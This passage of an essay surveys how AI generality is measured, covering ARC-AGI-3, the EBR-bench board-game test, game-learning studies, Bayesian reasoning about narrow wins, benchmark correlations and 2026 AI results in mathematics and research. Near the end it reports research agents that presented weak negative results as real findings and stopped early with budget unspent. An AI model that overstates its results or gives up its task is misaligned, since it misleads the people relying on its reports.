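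Each player had only one short attempt, so the test mostly measures how well prior knowledge fits a new game, plus what a player can learn in two minutes. It cannot measure what players would remember the next day. People may also have had more relevant experience than the word "unfamiliar" suggests, since the original games were among the most popular available. The scores are for models from 2025, and the next two tests give good reason not to assume that newer models would do as badly.

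### Working out the rules of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of small puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough for the player to learn the basic idea, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

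François Chollet, whose argument about skill and intelligence appeared earlier, co-founded the organisation and helped design the test. The games contain objects, simple geometry and basic physics, but no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, so they lack some of the cues that Dubey's players relied on. The designers also check that the games differ from one another. They consider two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

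The organisers measured how people play with about 500 members of the public, whom they had not selected for skill at puzzles. Each person attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. Between them, the participants solved every game. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in $a$ actions, where $a$ is at least $h$, scores

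$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The score mainly measures learning within a session, because a player who experiments aimlessly loses most of the credit.

In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2 per cent, beating the previous record of 7.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with its best harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72.

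With the harness that suited it best, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it usually needed no more actions than a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. The older models probably scored low mostly because they failed to work out the rules.

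The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so Astra's result is stronger than it first appears. In other respects the comparison favours the models. The score counts only actions, so a model can think for any length of time before each move. ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they completed in a limited session, which gave them a reason to try things quickly instead of thinking. A model that uses fewer actions than people has therefore not necessarily learned faster. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model and a person who play similarly may not have formed the same ideas about the game.

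Practice may also have helped. The organisation suspects that leading models had trained on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, which used static grids. One model used the tests' usual colour numbering without being told it. Models released since March could have practised on the public ARC-AGI-3 games or on imitations of them. The official scores come from unpublished games, and the rule against similar games limits how much such practice could help. But models could still have practised discovering the rules of small grid games in general, which would be a useful but narrower skill.

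Some models that did well on static puzzles did badly at these games. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. These models could find a rule from examples they were given but struggled when they had to obtain the examples by acting.

### Playing the same board game ten times

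The research group Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to test learning over a much longer period. The test uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives using a deck of cards. It covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play and offer up to 21 objectives. The models get the rules, a way to look up cards, a map and a folder for notes. They play the same five days repeatedly, and only the last few playthroughs count.

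Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that three leading models showed no improvement even over 30 playthroughs. They scored far below an experienced player who achieved 20 objectives. Newer models did better than older ones, but only because they started at a higher level.

Part of the problem was tactical. Damage removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to damage and got about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds. Random play lost 3.5 and got about five. The models also tried few different decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst and they could use most playthroughs to experiment.

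At that point the human baseline was one person's account of a recent game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better baseline from July and August 2026. Epoch recruited 15 people through personal and professional networks, paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, and gave them ten playthroughs with almost the same information and interface as the models had. It also changed the scoring to use the better of each player's final two playthroughs. Two people dropped out early. The best human achieved all 21 objectives.

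Epoch reports that since the release of Astra, leading models have outperformed the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best one. But Astra first excelled by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the difficulty of travel and damage. It got a perfect score on over half of its attempts this way, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page summarizing Ou's reports. Epoch banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning more broadly.

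Using the card was legal, and the best human had used it too. Finding it was a success at learning the game, much as finding the cyclic attack was a success at beating KataGo, but it is weaker evidence of how well Astra had learned everything else. The ban also makes comparisons with people slightly unfair to newer models, since the human participants were allowed to use the card.

To separate learning from initial ability, Epoch runs a model twice, once with eight practice playthroughs before the two that count and once with no practice. The difference between the two results is the model's learning score. In July, these scores were about zero or negative, and the finding was that models did not learn from playing this game. That finding was out of date by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting and other leading models had gained two or three.

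Epoch cannot calculate learning scores for people the way it does for models, because a person can play a game for the first time only once. Instead, it compares each person's last two playthroughs with their first two. People knew that the first ones did not count, so they may not have tried as hard to score, although Epoch saw no sign of this in the game records. Five objectives for a model and five for a person are therefore only roughly comparable.

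### How choices change with experience

Learning that has not yet led to wins can be absent from scores. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, looked at the quality of individual moves instead. Their participants, 32 master's and doctoral students, played 709 games in total. Each student played one of three games at least 11 times: Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, or CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board.

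Each game has a tempting but short-sighted move. In Othello, where players flip each other's discs, beginners like to flip as many as possible, but this often leaves them with fewer good moves later. The researchers used a solver, a search or a measure of the cat's escape routes to give every move a value $V$. They called a position a trap if the short-sighted move $g$ was much worse than the best one. Their main measure is then

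$$\text{trap avoidance} = \frac{\text{traps in which } V(\text{chosen move}) > V(g)}{\text{all traps}}$$

The typical student got better at avoiding traps within about ten games. Students also improved on more specific measures. All 12 who played Four in a Row chose the solver's best move more often by the end, which would happen in about one in 4,000 studies if each student were equally likely to improve or get worse. All nine who played CircleCat got better at cutting off the cat's exits. Other results were weaker. Seven of the 11 Othello players got better at keeping their options open, but seven or more would improve by chance 27 per cent of the time.

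The researchers also tested four language-model agents that save lessons from past games and use them later. Each played 128 games of each kind. The agents sometimes improved a little within a session but tended to lose the improvement, and they kept less of what they learned than the students did. They could describe good strategies without following them. In Four in a Row, an agent might talk about checking for an immediate win but then misjudge where a piece would land. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents had trouble applying what they wrote consistently.

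Wins and losses would have shown almost none of this. Fukai's (2026) Japanese digest of the paper, *Guo ら*, reports the paper's win rates for players' first and last ten games. The median student's win rate rose from 0 to 10 per cent in Four in a Row and did not change in the other two games. Three of the agents won no games in either period. The fourth won 10 per cent of its early games in Four in a Row and CircleCat, and none of its later ones.

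The agents played many more games than the students, so, as Fukai points out, these results don't show that people learn faster. They concern whether improvement lasts. A player can also avoid traps by chance. If a position has four moves, worth 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the short-sighted one is worth 2, a player who chose at random would avoid the trap three times out of four, so the agreement between several measures matters more than any one of them.

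The study appeared in August 2026, before Epoch found clear gains from practice in newer models. It tested only three games and included no agents trained directly on them, which would probably have beaten both the students and the agents tested. The students had an advantage over the agents of the time on these games, but the study doesn't show how today's best models would compare.

### Interface, vision and prompting

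Critics of these tests often suspect that a model failed because of how researchers connected it to the game. In several of the studies, researchers varied the connection, and whether the results support that suspicion depends on what they varied.

Slow reactions explain little of the gap between people and models in AI GameStore. The models could act only by choosing a list of key presses once a second, which should hurt them most in fast games, but they did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games that needed little coordination.

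Poor vision cannot explain the July results in Earthborne Rangers. Epoch chose that game partly because it is almost entirely text on cards, and Epoch also gave a route-finding tool to models that read the map badly. Vision may matter more in ARC-AGI-3, where *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits performance more than planning does. If so, models that failed at it may have been in a similar position to Dubey's players when the objects no longer looked like objects.

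Better instructions helped only partly. When Epoch gave three models a strategy guide by an experienced player, the models achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The models had evidently lacked some information about what to do, but they also had trouble doing it, like the agents that could describe a good Four in a Row strategy but had trouble following it. In informal trials at that time, code execution and more elaborate harnesses made no significant difference.

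Memory made the largest difference. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the conversation when it gets long. The table gives Astra's scores at different reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
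| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the low reasoning setting, Astra scored either 17.5 or 98 per cent on the same games, depending on the harness. With the Standard harness, it must have been losing much of what it had worked out, so a low score there does not show that it never learned the rules. More reasoning generally helped when Astra had to rely on its notes, perhaps because it could rebuild what it had lost, but made almost no difference otherwise.

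Memory settings affected scores in Earthborne Rangers too. Allowing a longer text before compaction raised Claude Fable 5's score by about 12 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.5's by about 13, or roughly two and a half to three objectives each, so no single setting would have been fair to both.

An outside audit by Generality Labs concluded that EBR-bench may measure continual learning but brings out less of it than models are capable of. The auditors found that the models' notes were full of anecdotes and contradictions, and suggested forcing models to reorganise them regularly. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will do in a long job with ordinary software, but it means we cannot tell from a low score whether the model failed to learn or failed to write down what it had learned.

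Human participants faced fewer such choices because they used their own memories. ARC Prize's testers had no scratchpad or code interpreter. In a separate trial with code tools, Astra wrote programs for individual games, including a maze solver that it extended when guards and moving patrols appeared. ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together, and does not compare it with the human baseline.

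## How far a narrow win supports a claim of generality

A model that does well in a game it has never practised gives us better evidence of general ability than a Go program that has played itself 57 million times. Bayes' rule shows how much better. Let $W$ be a win and $G$ the claim that the system is general, which we can treat for now as simply true or false. The probability of the claim after the win is

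$$P(G \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(W \mid G)\,P(G) + P(W \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

A win supports the claim only as far as a general system was more likely to win than a narrow one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start by giving the claim a probability of 10 per cent. If the developers trained the system specially for the task, a general system might win with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.8:

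$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.11$$

The win raises the probability that the system is general from 10 per cent to only 11. If the task was new to the system, and a narrow system would have won with probability 0.05, the same calculation gives 67 per cent. The formula doesn't include how hard people find the task. Beating a world champion is weak evidence of generality if special training would probably have been enough to win.

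The number of attempts matters too, as the table shows for the same starting probability of 10 per cent.

| What happened | Chance for a general system | Chance for a narrow system | Probability of generality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a task it had trained for | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Won a new task | 0.9 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Won two unrelated new tasks | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 97% |
| Won at least one of 20 new tasks | Almost 1 | 0.64 | 15% |
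| Lost a new task | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1% |

If a developer tries 20 tasks and announces only the win, we should put the probability that the system is general at 15 per cent, but we would put it at 67 per cent if we didn't know about the other 19 tasks. The figure for two wins assumes that the tasks have little in common. Chess and shogi are so alike that winning at shogi as well as chess would add much less evidence of generality.

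In practice, the hard part is estimating how often a narrow system would win. KataGo's developers publish its training record, so we know it was trained only on Go. Outsiders seldom know what a commercial language model was trained on, so ARC Prize could only suspect that leading models had been trained on puzzles like its own.

### A guarantee, and why an opponent can defeat it

Learning theorists have tried to put a limit on how badly a system can do in new conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a program that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is spam. It learns from one set of cases, the source (say, the mail of existing users), and then has to work on another, the target (the mail of a new user). Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the share of source cases that the program's learned rule $h$ gets wrong,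 and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the share of target cases. Leaving out an allowance for small samples, they proved that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\leq\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

An ordinary test measures the source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$. The divergence, $d(S,T)$, measures how different the source and target cases are, given the rules the program could have learned. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any one of these rules could achieve. If the source error is 2 per cent, half the divergence is 5 per cent and $\lambda$ is 1 per cent, the program will get at most 8 per cent of target cases wrong.

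These terms help explain why different changes to a game cause different problems. New positions under the old rules raise the divergence but not $\lambda$, because a perfect player would judge both old and new positions correctly. A changed rule can raise $\lambda$, since the right move in the old game may be wrong in the new one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that when $\lambda$ is large, we can't expect to find a good predictor for the target by training on the source alone.

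Developers can estimate the divergence without knowing the right answers. They collect cases from the source and the target, then train a second program to tell which set each case came from. The worse the program does, the smaller the estimated divergence. This is practical for a spam filter because the new user's mail arrives whether or not the filter works.

An opponent who chooses the situations makes the guarantee worthless. Suppose that a program misjudges one kind of position, which makes up 0.1 per cent of its training games, and judges everything else perfectly. Its source error is 0.001. Now an opponent learns to steer play so that the program faces only positions of that kind. The program and a perfect player disagree on 0.1 per cent of source positions and on all target positions, so half the divergence is at least 0.999. Even with $\lambda$ at zero, the right-hand side of the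 bound is at least

$$0.001 + 0.999 = 1$$

This puts no limit on how often the program can be wrong. The attacks on KataGo were roughly this kind of case, since they relied on positions that were rare in its training.

The proof also assumes that the cases in each set come independently from a fixed source. Someone training an adversary can look for positions that this particular program gets wrong, so the developers have no sample of target cases to measure beforehand. In a game, even a low error rate may be too high. If a program has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of making a losing mistake on each move, it will make at least one in about 39 per cent of games in which it plays 100 moves.

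The bound is only a ceiling. A program may do far better after a shift than the theory can promise.

### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Two models can learn different rules and still have the same error in the training setting. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere.

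One of their examples is a forecast made early in an epidemic. At that stage, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is how many days the infection lasts. Growth of 0.2 a day could mean a slow disease that lasts ten days or a fast one that lasts two:

$$0.3 - \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.7 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.2$$

Both versions fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, the slow disease has about 30 per cent of the population infected at its peak, and the fast one about 5 per cent. More early data of the same kind would not help a forecaster choose between the two versions.

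D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much larger set of images. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

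| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same scores on ordinary images, but their scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on the damaged images. Two copies also gave different answers for 16 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, so even copies with similar ObjectNet scores often made different mistakes.

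The team found a closer parallel to the Go attacks in a simplified neural network that they could analyse mathematically. Two copies with different random weights had the same ordinary error, but for either copy, the team could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error and hardly affected the other. Whether one model withstands an attack is therefore weak evidence about another model with the same score. The cyclic attack did carry over to other Go programs, but it won far less often until people adapted it.

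In the same table, BiT did better than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and on every altered set, often by a wide margin. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models trained on more data improved on robustness tests roughly in line with their ordinary scores. So ordinary scores can be a good guide to performance under new conditions when we compare models that differ a lot. They can be a poor guide when the models are nearly equal, so a developer choosing between two finished models with nearly the same score needs to test them under the new conditions.

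### Measures of generality

So far generality has been something that a system either has or lacks, but it comes in degrees. Chollet, who argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. In outline, his measure is

$$\text{average over tasks of}\quad \text{skill reached} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

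Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those in practice. Prior knowledge is the useful information the system started with, and experience is what it gained from practice. KataGo becomes very skilled, but only after tens of millions of games, so its efficiency is low. A person who plays fairly well after 100 games could score higher on efficiency.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because its formal version depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general procedure can find. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 is a practical substitute that gives higher scores to players who need fewer actions. But it counts only experience gained during the test, not in training, so two models with equal scores may have had very different amounts of relevant practice.

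José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate how much an agent can do from how evenly it can do it, so a less capable agent can be more general than a more capable one. They rank tasks by difficulty and measure how sharply the agent's success falls off as difficulty rises. If there are 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty, an agent that solves every task up to level 5 and none above it solves 50, and so does an agent that solves half the tasks at every level. The first is perfectly general up to its limit, while the second fails at some very easy tasks and solves some very hard ones.

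How uneven an AI system looks depends on how researchers define difficulty. If they rank tasks by how hard people find them, the system may look uneven partly because different tasks are hard for it than for people. Bhatia's puzzle-solving network, which failed on nearly finished puzzles, would look very uneven on that scale, but less so on a scale based on how rare each position was in its training.

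A stricter definition would require a general system never to lose to people at anything. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) shows that this may be impossible if the opponent can read the system's strategy. It uses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while the sums at stake grow. A program that always stops at once does worse than ordinary people, who usually let the sums grow. If the program continues often enough to avoid this, a person who knows its strategy can stop at the most profitable moment and come out ahead. The proof assumes that the program can't predict the person, so it doesn't show that superhuman generality is impossible in ordinary use.

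In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose giving up generality as a goal. They argue that people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess because other people are bad at it, and an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They think researchers should aim for systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any useful task, and measure progress by the speed of learning.

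Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They think a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

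Both sides could be right, since one is talking about what a brain could do without limits and the other about what it does within them. The proposal to measure learning speed has clear advantages over an endless checklist of skills, but researchers would still have to choose which tasks to include. A system that learns chess in an hour and can't learn to cook is a fast learner only if we leave cooking out of the average. Researchers would also have to choose the unit, since AlphaZero learned chess very quickly in terms of hours but extremely slowly in terms of games played.

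Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others when we average over every possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn, while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. They also argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on one task. This argument is more persuasive, but how much it matters depends on how much learning one task helps with the others, which has to be tested by experiment.

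### Scores that rise together

General-purpose language models provide a lot of data on this question because developers test each model on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Among people, chess skill and broad cognitive abilities are much more weakly correlated.

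Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts all the models on one scale. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The researchers fitted capability, difficulty and slope to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that one number can describe a model's abilities, which they acknowledge is "of course not the case". Even so, on benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores.

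They also checked how well the scale predicts the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time people need for them. The combined scale explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of that length. The typical single benchmark explained 62 per cent, and two benchmarks, including a well-known test of programming, predicted it worse than guessing the average. Some of these comparisons involved only a handful of models, but it is plausible that a combined scale generally predicts better than a single benchmark. A score on one benchmark mixes general ability with whatever is peculiar to that benchmark, and the peculiarities partly cancel out when we combine many benchmarks.

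### Does the choice of models or tests create the pattern?

Progress over time could by itself produce much of the correlation between benchmark scores. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI acknowledges that its correlations are higher for benchmarks with few results spread over many years.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of models improving over time. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models on five benchmarks, it captured 90 per cent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people taking cognitive tests. When he subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, so that each model was compared with what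 one would expect for its release date, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Time therefore explains part of the pattern, but models that score well for their release date on one benchmark still tend to score well on the others.

He also found signs that the general component was getting weaker. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from the year to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Krakauer points out that the later figure comes from only four models. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation to analyse.

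Larger samples also show one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac in which the figure was about 66 per cent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fitted a single scale to 733 model versions and 40 measures, some of them as recent as 2026. The median correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.88.

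The ranking of models seems not to depend heavily on which benchmarks are chosen. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, uses a different mix of benchmarks from Epoch's index but ranks 74 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84. However, most popular benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can present and score, so two collections can agree while both leave out the same kinds of work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates test questions by the abilities they demand, attributes disagreements about how many factors underlie benchmark scores to narrow sets of benchmarks and changing groups of models.

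The correlation between skills depends on which models are tested. Suppose we tested a Go program, a chess program and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins at all three tasks, and each scored 100 at its own and zero at the others. The correlation between any two tasks would be −0.5. The positive correlations come from studies of language models, which learn from overlapping collections of text and whose developers try to improve many skills at once. They support inferring one skill from another in models of that kind, but not in the Go program KataGo.

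They also do not show that a single ability causes the success. Krakauer compares this with an old dispute in psychology, where some researchers took the correlations between people's test scores as evidence of one underlying capacity and others thought the tests drew on overlapping sets of smaller skills. With language models, the correlation between scores may come partly from developers preparing their models for all the popular benchmarks. The explanation matters for predicting performance on a new task, because a shared ability should help there but preparation for the popular benchmarks might not.

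Even among language models, performance is uneven across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the single scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved pictures, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the pictures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a small second component that combines strength in agentic tasks, where a model has to carry out a series of actions, with weakness in vision and mathematics. The component was only borderline statistically significant. It describes a group of models at a particular time, and its link between Claude and weak mathematics has not held up well.

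### The mathematical results of 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

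Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model can't have memorised the answer. Claude, unlike AlphaZero, is a general-purpose model that also writes programs and holds conversations, so its broad range of abilities is clear without the proof. The proof shows that a system with that range can also reach the highest level in a specialised field. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument, though a system built only for mathematics might have got there sooner or with fewer resources.

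The proof was partly the work of the mathematician Levent Alpöge. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore better evidence of what the model can do with an expert than of what it would have achieved alone.

A single famous success could also be the best of many attempts, like the win in one of 20 tasks. The LessWrong user djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) largely answers this worry by starting from a list of problems instead of a list of successes. Of the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most often, 32 were solved within six months during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared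 with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Results across so many problems are strong evidence of general ability within mathematics, but weaker evidence of ability in fields where nobody can check the answers as reliably. Suppose these models are either good at hard intellectual work of every kind, or good only at work whose results a computer or an expert can quickly verify. We would expect success in mathematics in either case, so the proofs hardly help us decide between the two, just as a win after special training hardly helped in the first example.

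### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour the narrower hypothesis. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks.

Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which all three helped to write. The researchers took the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so no agent could look up the findings. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing power for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups as if they were conference submissions.

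The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But both of their papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the credit unspent, although they had never rated the papers good enough to accept in their own reviews. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all the same failures.

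This is useful evidence, but it comes from only two projects. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The original authors had spent months, and the researchers didn't give a human team six days with the same questions, so we don't know how a good scientist would have done in that time.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much two rejections should count. Suppose that an agent with real research ability would still fail to meet the standard 60 per cent of the time in six days, and an agent without it 95 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, and treating the two projects as independent, the probability that the agents have the ability becomes

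$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.95^2} \approx 0.29$$

With these invented numbers, the rejections are moderate evidence against the ability. Scores as low as 1 and 2 would be somewhat stronger evidence against it.

The word "growing" needs separate support, since a test at one time can show a gap but not whether it is widening. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models. The results could be quite different, since within three months newer models overturned Epoch AI's finding about practice at a board game.

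People who expect AI to automate research see the gap as temporary. They think research consists largely of tasks that agents can already do, and that agents will be able to do the rest as models improve. Kirgis and colleagues cite forecasts of this kind, along with a post by Anthropic called "When AI Builds Itself" and OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) offers some support for this view. An agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store, a long job with many practical obstacles, and needed human help only once, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. Still, the result of this messy task was easy to verify, because an app is either in the store or not.

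Mathematics raises a better objection to sharply dividing the two kinds of task. A computer can check a finished proof, but for most of the work there is no proof to check, and the mathematician has to decide which ideas are promising and when to abandon one. Terence Tao (2026) makes a similar point in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about a long-standing problem in algebra that an AI model helped to settle. The counterexample is very quick to verify, but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. A model that can help find such a counterexample evidently has some of the judgement that open-ended research requires.

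Defenders of the division can reply that reliable checking changes the search itself. A model can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and easily discard the failures, and its developers can reward it in training for every proof that passes. They can't reward good taste in research questions as easily. This probably explains part of the gap, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did have feedback. The AI reviews they requested identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results.
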